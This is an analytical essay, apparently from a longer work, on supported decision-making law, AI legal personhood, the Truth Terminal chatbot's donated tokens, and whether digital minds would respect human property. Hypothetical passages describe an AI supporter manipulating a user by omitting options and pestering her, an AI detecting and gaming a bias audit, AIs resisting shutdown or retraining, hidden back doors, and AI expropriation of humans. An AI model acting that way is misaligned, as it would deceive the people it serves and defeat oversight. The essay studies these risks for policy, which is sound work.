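In supported decision-making, a person keeps the legal right to decide, while supporters they have chosen explain the options and help communicate the decision. It therefore leaves owners with all their powers, unlike restraints on alienation, which protect owners by taking a power away. Campaigners developed the idea largely for people with intellectual disabilities, whose parents often became their guardians as a matter of routine when they turned 18. It might also suit healthy adults who struggled to understand an economy run by digital minds.

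### Article 12

Supported decision-making draws much of its legal force from Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2006). Governments that join must recognise that people with disabilities "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others", and must give them access to the support they need to exercise it. Safeguards must ensure that any measure affecting legal capacity respects the person's will and preferences, is free of conflict of interest and undue influence, lasts for the shortest time possible and is reviewed regularly and independently. The article also protects the equal right of people with disabilities to own property and control their own finances.

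The treaty doesn't say outright whether a guardian may ever decide for a disabled adult. In *General comment No. 1*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2014) concluded that no guardian may. It distinguished legal capacity, which everyone has by virtue of being human, from mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions, and held that a lack of skill never justifies taking away legal capacity. The committee rejected the usual test of whether someone can understand and weigh a decision, arguing that officials apply it in a discriminatory way and cannot accurately assess the inner workings of a mind. It concluded that governments must abolish even partial guardianship, and that offering support alongside it is not enough. If nobody can discover what a person wants, the committee requires others to act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences,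 not on their best interests.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities originally defined substituted decision-making as a system in which the person loses legal capacity, someone else can choose the decision-maker, and decisions are based on the person's best interests. In 2018 the committee replaced the "and" with "or", so a system with any one of these features now counts as substituted decision-making.

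Several governments had already rejected this reading. Australia declared in 2008 that the treaty allows substituted decisions as a last resort, and when Canada joined in 2010, it reserved the right to keep using them. The United States has signed the treaty but never ratified it. The law professor Nina Kohn (2021) calls the committee's interpretation "not defensible". In 2015 Melvyn Freeman and colleagues warned in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that the interpretation could harm people with severe mental illness by denying them treatment when they were too ill to consent.

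The treaty's wording supports the critics. A time limit and regular review make little sense for help that a person can end at any time, so the drafters probably expected some measures to be compulsory. Even Amita Dhanda, a legal scholar who shares the committee's view, concedes that the text does not prohibit substituted decisions (Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell, 2013).

The committee has a better argument, which is that families and courts may keep using guardianship as long as it is available. Courts in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan can appoint either a guardian or a "co-decision-maker", who must accept any reasonable decision that is unlikely to cost the person money. Only 30 of 446 applications were for a co-decision-maker, while more than 90% were for a guardian.

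If everyone has legal capacity because they are human, no judge could take Amir's land on the grounds that a digital mind would manage it better. National laws may protect owners less. In 2018, Peru ended guardianship based on disability, but its civil code still lets judges restrict adults for "bad management" if they have lost more than half their property and have a spouse or children who stand to inherit. Amir could meet this test, since he has a daughter and has lost three-quarters of his wealth.

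### How an agreement works

Suppose Nora, a 24-year-old Texan with a mild intellectual disability, has inherited $60,000 and wants her aunt to help her manage it. The Texas Legislature's *Supported Decision-Making Agreement Act* (2015), the first American law of its kind, provides a form of a few pages. Nora names her aunt and ticks the areas where she wants help, such as health or money. Both women sign the form in front of a notary or two witnesses aged 14 or older.

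The aunt may then collect bank statements, explain Nora's choices to her and pass on Nora's decisions, but may not decide anything herself. She must act loyally, without self-interest, and avoid conflicts of interest. If the bank receives a copy of the agreement, it "shall rely on the agreement" and is not liable for anything it does in good faith as a result. A bank employee who has cause to believe that the aunt is exploiting Nora must report it to the state.

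Nora or her aunt can end the agreement at any time. It also ends if the state finds that the aunt has abused or exploited Nora, or if a court-appointed guardian takes over. The act is meant only for people who are not incapacitated enough to need a guardian, so many people already under guardianship cannot use it.

British Columbia's *Representation Agreement Act* (1996) covers people with more severe impairments. Someone who could not make an ordinary contract can still appoint a representative. Factors in judging whether they are able to do so include whether they can show preferences and whether they trust the representative. The representative may help with decisions or make them, and can handle routine finances such as bills, pension income and investments. The representative must consult the person and follow their wishes, but only where this is reasonable. If the person's wishes, beliefs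 and values are unknown, the representative must act in the person's best interests. The Act, which advocates cite as a model more often than any other law, would therefore probably not meet the committee's corrected definition.

Colombia abolished guardianship for adults with disabilities in 2019. A disabled person and a supporter can instead make a support agreement before a notary or an official conciliator, who must first speak to the disabled person alone. The agreement lasts at most five years. If it covers a type of transaction, such as selling a house, the person must use the supporter for it, or a court can annul the deal. Judges can still appoint a supporter for someone who cannot express any wishes and authorise that supporter to act for them, so Colombia has greatly narrowed substituted decision-making but not quite ended it.

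| | Texas | British Columbia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be the supporter | Any adult | An adult, the public trustee or, for money, a trust company or credit union; usually not a paid carer | An adult or an organisation |
| Whether the supporter can decide | No | Yes, within the agreement | Only with the person's mandate or a court's permission |
| Main check on money | Duty of loyalty | Usually a monitor, or two representatives who must agree | Private meeting with a notary or conciliator |
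| How it ends | Either side ends it, the state finds abuse, or a guardian takes over | The person revokes it | The person ends it, or it expires |
| Whether guardianship still exists | Yes | Yes | Not for disability |

### What the pilots can show

Supported decision-making has spread much faster than the evidence for it has grown. At least 40 American states now mention it in their laws, according to *State supported decision making laws and court decisions*, and by late 2024 eighteen had statutes on formal agreements. The National Center for State Courts describes pilot results as positive in *Supported Decision making*, but most American guardianships still appear to be full ones.

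The pilots of supported decision-making were small. In one well-known project in Massachusetts, evaluators followed nine people with intellectual disabilities for two years and found no abuse by supporters. But even if one supporter in ten were dishonest, a group of nine supporters would have a 39% chance of including no dishonest ones. The project also chose its participants carefully and had no comparison group under guardianship, so it can't show how supporters would behave in a national scheme with little oversight.

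In 2013, Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell looked for research on the quality of supported decisions and for figures on abuse, and found neither. They did find some data on who uses the system. In British Columbia, one registry recorded 989 standard agreements over three and a half years, and nearly 90% of them named a relative as representative. In a smaller study there of people with broader health agreements, more than 80% spoke to their representative at least several times a week, but nobody had recorded what happened in those conversations.

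The nearest controlled evidence comes from medicine, where doctors and patients sometimes choose a treatment together. Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell describe a review of eleven randomised trials of this practice. Five found better outcomes, five found no difference, and one found only long-term effects. This is mildly encouraging for supported decision-making, but a supporter is more likely than a doctor to stand to inherit the person's property.

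Recent research has added little evidence about supported decision-making in financial matters. *Support for decision-making guidance in England* (2025) reviewed 40 guides and similar resources, only three of which dealt specifically with financial decisions. Spain reformed its law in 2021, but researchers there were still testing a questionnaire to measure supported decision-making when *Supported Decision-Making Inventory* appeared in 2026. There is still no reliable estimate of how often supporters steal, or of how that compares with theft by guardians.

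Older people, who own most of the property at risk, may also find it harder to get support recognised. Whitlatch and Diller (2022), in *Supported Decision-Making*, attribute this partly to courts and services that put older people's protection before their autonomy, and to mistaken assumptions about dementia.

### When support becomes control

The most serious objection is that a supporter can steer a person while everyone treats the decision as the person's own. Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell point out that a supporter can do this without bad intentions. Nora's aunt might sound more enthusiastic about a savings account than about a college course, or misread a shrug as agreement. Nora might also prefer to do whatever her aunt suggests, as many patients prefer to leave decisions to their doctor. The bank might start asking the aunt what she thinks. They warn that, in the worst case, the arrangement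 would be only "a facade of support".

Kohn's later article adds that a supporter's values affect which facts seem relevant and which options seem possible. She gives the example of a supporter who dislikes one of the person's friends and keeps raising the subject. After a quarrel, the person agrees to stop seeing the friend. The supporter then blocks the friend's number and never mentions the matter again. The same method would work to get the person to agree to sell a house.

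Some American statutes make it easier for supporters to exploit the people they support. Alaska, Delaware and Nevada let a supporter enforce a person's decision without involving the person, who may have changed their mind. North Dakota protects supporters from claims of ordinary negligence. In Alaska, a person needs two witnesses or a notary to end an agreement, which may be hard to arrange if they rely on the supporter for transport and paperwork. Kohn concludes that these laws give supporters power with fewer checks than guardians face, since most impose no duty of loyalty and none requires training.

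Guardianship can also continue under the name of support. The UN committee complained that Azerbaijan was making substituted decisions through measures "purported" to be support, according to the International Disability Alliance, which collects the committee's findings.

### Monitors, several supporters and the alternative

In British Columbia, a person who gives a representative authority over routine finances must also name a monitor to watch the representative. If the monitor resigns or dies, the representative's authority is suspended until a replacement is appointed or a court decides that none is needed. No monitor is required if the representative is a spouse, a trust company, a credit union or the public trustee, or if two or more representatives must agree on everything.

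Having a monitor should stop some theft, because a dishonest nephew would have to fool or recruit a second person. It does less to stop a supporter from steering Nora's choices, because a monitor who reads the accounts sees what she bought but not which alternatives her aunt left out. Monitors are also often friends or relatives, who may share the aunt's opinions about what is good for Nora.

Defenders of supported decision-making can also reply that guardians steer people too, but have less need to because they can act without the person's agreement. April Parks moved the Norths out of their home and sold their belongings without theirs. A supporter in Texas would have had to persuade them, and they could have refused. Kohn thinks such comparisons are often unfair because they compare guardianship at its worst with support at its best. Modern laws direct guardians to follow the person's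 wishes in most cases, though she accepts that practice falls well short of those laws.

The right to refuse therefore protects people well against someone like Parks, who had little hope of talking the Norths into anything. It protects them much less against a skilled persuader, who might well prefer being a supporter to being a guardian, because a supporter has no judge to convince and, in most places, no accounts to file.

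### An AI as the supporter

An AI could be very good at helping people make their own decisions. It could explain a tenancy agreement ten times in simple words without losing patience, and learn to understand someone whose speech few people can follow. The UN committee wants governments to provide support at little or no cost, including to people who have no friends or family to ask. Many of them may realistically have no one to help them except an AI. If humans lived among digital minds, nearly all of them might need this kind of help.

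Texas requires a supporter to be an adult, which rules out an AI, but Nora's aunt could still ask an AI what each letter means and read out the answer. Nora could also ask the AI herself, since asking for advice doesn't require legal authorization. In British Columbia, a digital mind that ran a trust company could control a person's routine finances through the company, and would be exempt from the monitor rule that applies to a neighbour.

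Suppose Nora's AI reads all her post, tells her which choices matter and reminds her of what she said last month. It thinks she should put her $60,000 into a particular fund. It truthfully describes three of the ten sensible things she could do with the money. She can reject all three, but she can't choose an option she hasn't heard of. If she says no to the fund, the AI can keep asking until she agrees. If it asks every week and she has an independent 5% chance of agreeing each time, there is a 93% chance that she agrees within a year.

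Several existing safeguards would do little to help her. She can dismiss the AI, but she would first need to discover a reason to do so, and the AI supplies most of her information. The committee recognises undue influence by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation between the two parties, and a friendly, truthful AI might show none of them. The English presumption of undue influence could work better, but it might not help if the AI took nothing for itself and only guided her money towards a company that shared its goals.

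To deal with the repeated requests, the law could require Nora to confirm any large transfer by speaking to the bank herself on three dates fixed in advance. If she had a 5% chance of agreeing on each date, the chance of her agreeing on all three would be about one in 8,000. Like a waiting period, though, this rule would not help if the AI had permanently changed her mind.

Protecting Nora from a lasting change of mind would require another source of information. Colombia's private meeting could provide one if the notary did more than check that she was willing. The notary could bring a list of options written without the AI and ask her why she had rejected each. If she had never heard of seven of them, the notary could postpone the transfer while a human adviser went through them with her. Nora would still make the decision, and the notary would not have to judge whether it was wise.

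An AI can also be tested for favouritism in a way that a human supporter, such as an aunt, cannot. An auditor could give Nora's question to 1,000 copies of the AI, telling half that one company owns the fund and the other half that a different company does. If 60% of the first group recommended the fund and only 50% of the second did, the difference would be unlikely to be chance and would be good evidence of favouritism. A capable digital mind might recognise the test and answer impartially until it was over. Auditors could make this harder by mixing the altered questions with ordinary requests, but they would need access to the AI that its owner could not refuse.

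## Truth Terminal and whether an AI can own property or act as guardian

A digital mind that persuades someone to give up property needs somebody who can legally receive it. In 2024 a chatbot called Truth Terminal attracted gifts that were soon worth millions of dollars on paper. The chatbot could not own them, so they belonged first to the man who built it and later to a foundation.

### A grant to a chatbot

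Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher, made Truth Terminal by training an open-weight model on his conversations with Claude Opus. Truth Terminal wrote posts for an account on X, many of them about a mock religion based on an obscene internet joke. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* (Lazar, 2024) reports that Ayrey filtered out racist posts and chose which messages the model would answer.

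In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began talking to the bot on X. The Daily Dot reports that it asked him for money for its projects, including a stipend for Ayrey. It also proposed launching a cryptocurrency that only people who had engaged with it enough could buy. Andreessen sent a one-time grant of 0.866 bitcoin, then worth about $50,000, and Ayrey confirmed that it had arrived.

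A court would have little reason to undo this gift. Andreessen knew he was dealing with an AI, and he is a billionaire, so the gift was no larger a share of his wealth than $10 is for someone with $200,000.

That October an anonymous developer created a coin called GOAT in honour of the mock religion. An X user invited the bot to post a wallet address where people could send it some, and it did. On 20 October the price of GOAT reached 52 cents, making the bot's 1.93 million coins worth about $1 million. By January 2025 the bot's wallets held more than 500 kinds of donated token with a paper value of $43 million, according to Vasileva, in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*. One token accounted for more than $25 million of this, and selling the holdings quickly would have destroyed most of their value.

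### Who held the money

Truth Terminal could not spend its tokens itself. Lazar describes Ayrey as the agent's agent, because the bot could act only through him. People sent the bot messages to trick it into transferring the tokens, which was pointless for the same reason. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* quotes Ayrey saying that he managed the wallet and would move it to "a legal entity (trust or similar)".

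Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, offered the bot its own wallet. It answered by asking what species Russell was, possibly meaning Armstrong's dog, and traders bid up a coin named Russell. A wallet that only the bot could open would have given it control of the tokens but not legal ownership.

Pandey reports in *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* that Ayrey found, after a review, that he was legally responsible for the wallet and the bot's intellectual property. According to IQ.wiki, existing law treated the tokens as his personal property. He therefore risked a large tax bill on coins he could not easily sell.

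In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to take over the wallets and the intellectual property. It could hire staff and buy computer chips for the bot. Ayrey and a finance committee agreed to sell 15 million units of the coin Fartcoin privately to an anonymous buyer. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) describes the foundation as a short-term solution until the bot can become autonomous. Autonomy would need a change in the law, so for now humans have to hold the assets and run the foundation.

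The bot needed someone willing to hold its assets as well as people willing to give them. If Ayrey had spent the bitcoin on a car, the bot could not have sued him. He had a financial reason to stay loyal, since he held 1.25 million GOAT that people had given him, and its value depended on the bot's fame. He also told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". He may have been half joking, but a digital mind could use both money and charm to keep a human holder loyal.

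### Companies that follow a program

The law recognises human beings as persons, as well as entities such as companies that statutes allow to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI is neither. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that a machine cannot be the author of a copyrighted work, partly because an author must be able to own property, which a machine cannot do.

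A company can own property and let software make its decisions. Under a uniform act that nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract between the people or companies using them, even if no human reviews the terms. So a company could buy Amir's land through an AI agent without any human reading the deed first.

Trusts are nearly as flexible. Many states allow a directed trust, in which the trustee must follow someone else's instructions unless doing so would be wilful misconduct. The instructions can come from a company that takes its own instructions from software. An AI can't be the beneficiary of an ordinary trust, but many states allow trusts for a purpose instead of a person, often for no more than 21 years. Helen could probably use one to leave money to keep her assistant running.

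Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that a program could control a company with no human owners. A founder sets up a limited liability company with herself as its only member. She adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides. She transfers property to the company and then resigns. If the company survives without her, the program in effect owns the property, even though no legislature has granted rights to AIs.

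The main obstacle is that a company with no members usually dissolves; under one widely used model act, this happens after 90 days. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule. He also suggests that two companies could own each other, so each would always have a member.

Matthew Scherer replied in 2018 that legislators never meant to create companies without members and that courts would be unlikely to read the statutes that way. Lynn LoPucki took the possibility more seriously, warning that companies run by algorithms would suit criminals and that states competing for incorporation fees would be slow to stop them. Scherer seems right about how most judges would react, since a company that nobody owns serves none of the usual purposes of company law. American banks also generally have to identify a human who controls a company before opening its account, though a company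 that dealt only in cryptocurrency might manage without a bank.

A digital mind would seldom need Bayern's design, because an ordinary company can continue to exist with one cooperative member, who only has to avoid interfering with the program.

### An AI as trustee

A trustee holds property for a beneficiary and must manage it with judgment and loyalty. In 1992 the law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, and imagined it taking over the role in three stages. First, a human trustee uses a program for investment advice. Later, the program makes nearly all the decisions and the human only signs the papers. Finally, someone setting up a trust names the program as trustee to avoid paying a human's fee.

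Solum considered the objection that a trustee who breaches her duties must repay the losses and may go to prison for theft, whereas a program has no money and can't be imprisoned. He answered that insurance could cover the losses, that companies already serve as trustees though they can't be imprisoned either, and that a program with no desires of its own has no motive to steal. But a digital mind has lasting goals, so it could have a motive. An insurer would also find it hard to set a premium for one that might behave perfectly for thirty years and then take everything.

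The objection about judgment was that a trustee has to deal with events the trust's author never foresaw. She may have to decide whether to help a beneficiary in sudden need or settle a lawsuit. Solum thought that only experience could show whether an AI would handle such decisions well. AI systems have improved so much since 1992 that this objection is now far weaker.

A trust could also leave the hard decisions to a human, but a critic might then say that the human with the discretion is the real trustee. Solum replied that this would be an odd description if the program ran the trust for years and hardly ever needed the human.

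The law has stayed at Solum's second stage. An AI cannot be a trustee because a trustee must be able to hold title, but a human or trust company serving as trustee may rely heavily on software. A trustee who signs whatever the program produces without thinking breaches her duty to use her own judgment. The beneficiary would have to discover the breach, which is difficult because a trustee who reads every recommendation and always agrees looks much the same from outside.

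### Company guardians and AI health care proxies

Many places let companies act as guardians, mostly for managing money. In England and Wales, a court can appoint a trust corporation as deputy (the local term for a guardian) for someone's property, but only individuals can make decisions about their care. California similarly limits trust companies to managing property, although it lets some charities handle both property and care. German courts can appoint an association when no suitable individual is available, and the association must then assign the work to particular people.

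The German rule ensures that a named human deals with each case. Under the English rule, a digital mind that ran a trust corporation could control a ward's savings, subject to court supervision. To decide where the ward lived, it would have to persuade an individual deputy.

An AI might also gain a role in medical decisions. Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, imagines people training a companion to express their wishes about end-of-life treatment, so that their family would hear them in a familiar voice. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the companion's directions had the same legal force as a written document. Huntington (2026), in *The Impact of AI Companions on Family Law*, also asks whether people can appoint a companion as health care proxy, the person who makes medical decisions for someone who no longer can. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the Hastings Center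 Report, calls for legal clarity on the same question. It distinguishes companions that know the patient from chatbots with no training on the patient's values.

An AI companion could help a patient who has no close family, and it might remember her wishes better than a distant cousin would. But her relatives would struggle to tell whether it was reporting her wishes or its own, especially if it had spent years shaping hers.

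Authority over a person's medical decisions can also lead to rights in their property. Huntington notes that Colorado lets people designate another human as a decision-maker, and that a state with such a law could add AI companions as an option. Colorado's law also lets the designated person inherit if the other dies without a will, and gives them priority for appointment as guardian or conservator, unless the parties exclude these rights. A legislature that added AI companions to help with a patient's treatment, without changing the rest of the law, could also give the companions a claim to the patient's house.

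### Rights for AIs, and laws against them

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them. They want to prevent violent conflict between humans and AIs as capable as humans. By default, such an AI belongs to the company that made it, which will want to shut it down or retrain it if its goals are wrong. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and the company has a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

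A promise not to attack would not solve the problem, because nobody could enforce it after a successful attack. Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. For example, humans might supply computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain leaves both sides better off, and the prospect of many more gives them more to gain from peace than from victory. Salib and Goldstein compare AI contract rights to the rights that companies already have, and think AIs probably don't need political rights such as the vote.

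Their proposal could help people who lose property, because an AI with savings could pay damages and would have a reason to avoid owing them. A court can take nothing from an AI with no assets. If Helen's assistant itself owned her house, she could sue it without having to find the company behind it.

The proposal also assumes that people benefit from the bargains they agree to. Amir agreed to every sale of his land and still lost a quarter of his wealth in the first round. Trade on those terms might keep the peace, since the AI would gain from every deal, but it would not keep Amir's land in human hands. (Whether AI owners would respect human owners' property rights is the subject of the next section.)

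Several American states have instead ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho banned personhood for AI in 2022, along with personhood for animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. Opposition to legal rights for rivers and other natural features partly motivated all three laws.

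Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would stop an AI from owning or controlling property, including bank accounts and digital assets, and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Any assets connected with an AI would belong to the human or organisation responsible for it. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of the session in December 2026.

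These measures would have changed little for Truth Terminal, whose tokens already belonged to Ayrey. Ohio's ban on AI managers would block a company like Bayern's, but a human manager could still follow an AI's advice every time.

### Where a human or company is enough

The table shows who can receive property or hold each office under present law, and what recognising AIs as legal persons would add.

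| Route | Who can take it now | What AI personhood would add |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | A human, company or foundation | The AI could hold title itself |
| Sale | A human or company, with software doing the bargaining | The AI could buy in its own name, and the seller could sue it |
| Trusteeship | An adult or an authorised company | The AI could hold title, but might still need permission to act as trustee |
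| Guardianship of money | An adult and, in many places, a company or charity | Little, unless the law also opened the office to AIs |
| Control by statute | A government | Nothing, unless AIs also got the vote or public office |

None of these routes requires an AI to be a legal person. Personhood would mainly free a digital mind from relying on a human or company to hold property for it. Such a holder might betray it, go bankrupt or lose a lawsuit. That reliance gives human owners some protection, because the holder can refuse to cooperate and a court can order the holder to return the property. The protection is weakest against a superhuman persuader, which could choose its holder from billions of people and needs only one who will stay loyal.

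Legislators who wanted to keep AIs out of these roles would therefore have to regulate who makes the decisions as well as who holds the title. They could require a guardianship company to name a human who decides each case and can explain the decision to a judge without help. This would expose a guardian who had never read the file, but it would be much less effective against one who had read everything and come to agree with a digital mind after talking it over.

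## Would digital minds respect human property as people respect pensioners' property?

Retired people own a great deal, produce little and could not defend their savings by force, yet governments rarely confiscate those savings. Some writers on AI expect digital minds to treat human owners much the same way, at least if the law lets digital minds own property too. These writers are responding to the fear that AIs will openly seize human property by force or by statute. Their arguments apply less well to property that humans lose through gifts, bad bargains or guardianships.

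### The comparison with pensioners

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He wrote that people choosing a country to retire to would care less about the inhabitants' values than about low prices and safety from thieves. He thought humans should choose their robots the same way. He argued that humans could have a long and prosperous retirement if robots kept the peace with them under the same law the robots used among themselves.

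Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, where Assadi works, has taken the comparison further. He imagines AIs that work for wages and buy whatever they want, even if they want only paperclips, while humans live on their capital and state benefits. Barnett thinks AIs would inherit human culture, so taking human wealth would be unpopular, as taking old people's wealth is now. AIs would also become obsolete as newer models appeared, so they would not want a norm of robbing the obsolete. A plot to seize everything could fail or leak, whereas a very able AI could get rich by earning high wages.

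Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that humans' shares will be worth something, and governments will be able to tax AIs to pay for a basic income, only if today's laws and contracts survive. He therefore wants AIs to have their own reasons to support those laws.

Pensioners have advantages that humans living alongside digital minds might lack. Pensioners vote, and most younger voters have elderly relatives and expect to be old themselves, whereas no AI will ever become human. Even though pensioners' property is safe from governments, relatives and scammers still take some of it.

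Katja Grace raised a related doubt in an early blog post, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. People may refrain from looting the elderly because they are kind, not because the law is strong. She proposed looking at groups whom most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression was that the law still protects them to some degree, though she had not studied the question closely. She also noted that it is easy to steal from minorities "under the guise of justice", which fairly describes what Oklahoma's county judges did.

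### Fear of being next

Assadi thinks human owners could be safe even if AIs were not kind and humans had nothing to offer them, whereas Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to want human labour. He asks why the other 49 American states don't confiscate Alaska's property, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to allow it, and they would easily win a war. His main answer is that if they did, every other owner would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. AIs that confiscated human property would face the same problem with one another.

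Assadi's historical evidence comes from Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. He told Daniel Filan in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was in a civil war at the time, so confiscation can't account for all of this decline. The Bolsheviks were also taking farms and factories from the people who ran them. Taking land from humans who only collect the rent would do much less direct damage, so Assadi's case depends almost entirely on the fear it would cause among AIs.

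He sets three conditions for that fear to work. AIs must develop gradually, so that they spend years working alongside humans under the same property law. There must be many kinds of AI, with different abilities. And they must find it hard to coordinate, since AIs that could coordinate perfectly would not need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi expects coordination to stay difficult because AIs will keep secrets and struggle to make binding promises. For example, two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce their treaty, but either might hide a back door in it.

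The argument fails if one AI quickly outgrows the rest of the economy, because there would then be no other owners for it to frighten by taking human property. Such an AI would most likely come from a feedback loop in which AIs rapidly improve their own software, and in January 2026 Assadi put the chance of that loop at 5% to 10%. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5% to 10% even if governments follow his advice on property rights, and he thinks it might be twice as high if they don't.

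A very large gap in ability might also leave humans outside the system, as ants are outside ours. Assadi replied that people don't trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer. A man selling ice cream on a beach may not understand how Amazon works, but Amazon doesn't take his cart. Filan was not fully persuaded. He pointed out that a pig can understand in some sense that it doesn't want to die, and people kill pigs anyway.

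### Useful owners and useless ones

Filan's main objection is that AIs could distinguish between owners who do useful work and owners who don't. An AI with a job could then watch humans lose their property without fearing for its own. Assadi answers that better models will replace the AI. It will then be living on its savings, as the humans were, and the norm it helped create will leave those savings unprotected.

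Some AIs might be so good that they never expect to become obsolete. Filan imagined such AIs making up 60% of the workforce and weaker ones the other 40%. Assadi thought the weaker AIs would respond to an attack on humans by striking or demanding higher pay. Filan replied that the strongest AIs could confiscate the weaker ones' computers too and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi argued that this would gain them little if the economy still needed small, cheap models for repetitive jobs, and that the weaker AIs might destroy their own computers first.

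A critic of Barnett's argument doubted that AIs would keep fearing their successors. Someone might eventually work out how to build AIs that reliably share their makers' goals. Each generation could then build successors that would look after it, and would not need a norm protecting the obsolete. Humans, or perhaps the first powerful AIs, would be the last owners with anything to fear. Barnett replied that such methods will always be imperfect and that goals drift over time. The critic expected the losses from these imperfections to shrink quickly with each generation.

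Much depends on how quickly the risk of being robbed by successors falls from one generation to the next. Suppose each generation has a 10% chance of producing successors that rob it and all earlier ones. An AI that expected 20 more generations would face an 88% chance of losing its property, and would have strong reason to defend the norm of respecting earlier generations' property. If the chance instead halved with each generation, the total risk would be only about 19%, and the AI might prefer to focus on building loyal successors.

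Even a small risk of expropriation adds up if it recurs often. Bryan Caplan, debating Hanson on Econlib (2016), considered a world of "ems", software copies of human brains that experience thousands of years in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the risk would be around 40% a year. Hanson answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would follow the first year or two. Caplan's figure assumes that the risk per generation stays constant. It could fall, because a norm that had survived a hundred generations might be stronger than a new one. It could also rise after a first confiscation. Assadi conceded to Filan that one confiscation might set off others, though he thought AIs might police each other to prevent this.

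### Taking that alarms nobody

Another critic told Barnett that he had ignored the problem of collective action. If one AI can get away with robbing an older one, its crime barely affects what other AIs will do later, so it may as well take the money before another AI does. Barnett replied that individual theft differs from collective confiscation. Ordinary criminal law deals with a lone thief. Seizing the wealth of a whole group, such as everyone over 90, requires a collective decision, and those who make it know they are setting a norm that will apply to them when they are old.

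Barnett's argument is stronger than the critic's on confiscation, but lawful taking fits neither of his categories. When Helen's assistant obtains her house, or a better-informed buyer picks out Amir's best plots, one digital mind acts alone, so no group of AIs considers the precedent, and the criminal law doesn't treat the gift or sale as theft. The critic's reasoning applies in full here, because each gift or sale has almost no effect on the norm, and an AI that refrains may only be leaving the property for another to take.

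Assadi accepts that taking part of a group's property can make economic sense. He contrasts two American policies towards Native land. Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties and expelled the Cherokee, which Assadi considers irrational because tribes further west learned not to trust American promises and fought harder. Thomas Jefferson had wanted to obtain most of the land through what Assadi calls "semi-coerced" sales. Assadi told Filan that Jefferson's plan was economically rational, though he did not call it just. Fear of a bad reputation was a much weaker reason to avoid Jefferson's method than to avoid Jackson's.

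Purchases did alarm some Native people. In 1809 William Henry Harrison, the governor to whom Jefferson had explained his plan, bought about three million acres by treaty, and the Shawnee leader Tecumseh then organised several tribes to resist further sales. But the United States did not depend on those tribes. It depended on white landowners, who had no reason to think they were next. The same could happen with AIs. If buying up human land frightened only other humans, it would do the buyers little harm.

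Guardianship might seem more alarming because it doesn't require the owner's consent, but whether other owners worry probably depends on whether the stated ground could ever apply to them. Officials in Osage County chose wards largely by ancestry, so a white banker had nothing to fear from the system and might profit from it. In Nevada the ground was frailty in old age, which any voter might face, and the state rewrote its rules within a few years of the first press reports. The two cases are ninety years apart and differ in many other ways, so they are only weak evidence for this.

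Suppose a court appoints a guardian for Amir because he manages his land far worse than the best available AI would. Every AI except the best would also fail that test, so an older model with savings should fear the ruling as much as confiscation. If the court instead appointed the guardian because a biological brain reads too slowly to follow modern contracts, the ruling wouldn't threaten any AI, since no AI has a biological brain. A digital mind that wanted Amir's land would therefore have good reason to argue for the second ruling.

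In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Grace anticipates this problem. If an obvious boundary separates the victims from everyone else, she writes, taking their property may look like a special case, "a good stopping point on a slippery slope". She recommends having many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, all under the same laws, so that no boundary stands out. For guardianship, this would mean a single test of capacity for humans and AIs, so any ruling against Amir would also set a precedent against ageing AIs. That precedent would worry ageing AIs less if they could buy an upgrade after failing the test.

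### Would weaker AIs want protection too?

Weaker AIs would also own property and deal with stronger persuaders, so they might campaign for rules that protected humans as well. They can be manipulated too. In tests, for example, hidden instructions misled AI bargaining agents. Weaker AIs that still did useful work could also press their demands by refusing to work, a form of pressure humans would no longer have.

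AIs would give up little by including humans in such rules. If humans held 0.01% of all wealth, taking all of it would make AIs as a group only about 0.01% richer. An AI that lost even 0.1% of its property to stronger persuaders each year would gain far more from a general ban on exploiting weaker parties than from taking its share of what humans own.

But weaker AIs might not ask for the protections that humans need. An AI worried about hidden instructions would want verified messages and the right to inspect another system's code. Neither would help Helen, who gave away her house because she was fond of her assistant. Waiting periods help humans, but to a digital mind that thought a thousand times faster, three days would feel like more than eight years. AIs would probably want deadlines of minutes, and a law that gave everyone four minutes to cancel a sale would not help Amir.

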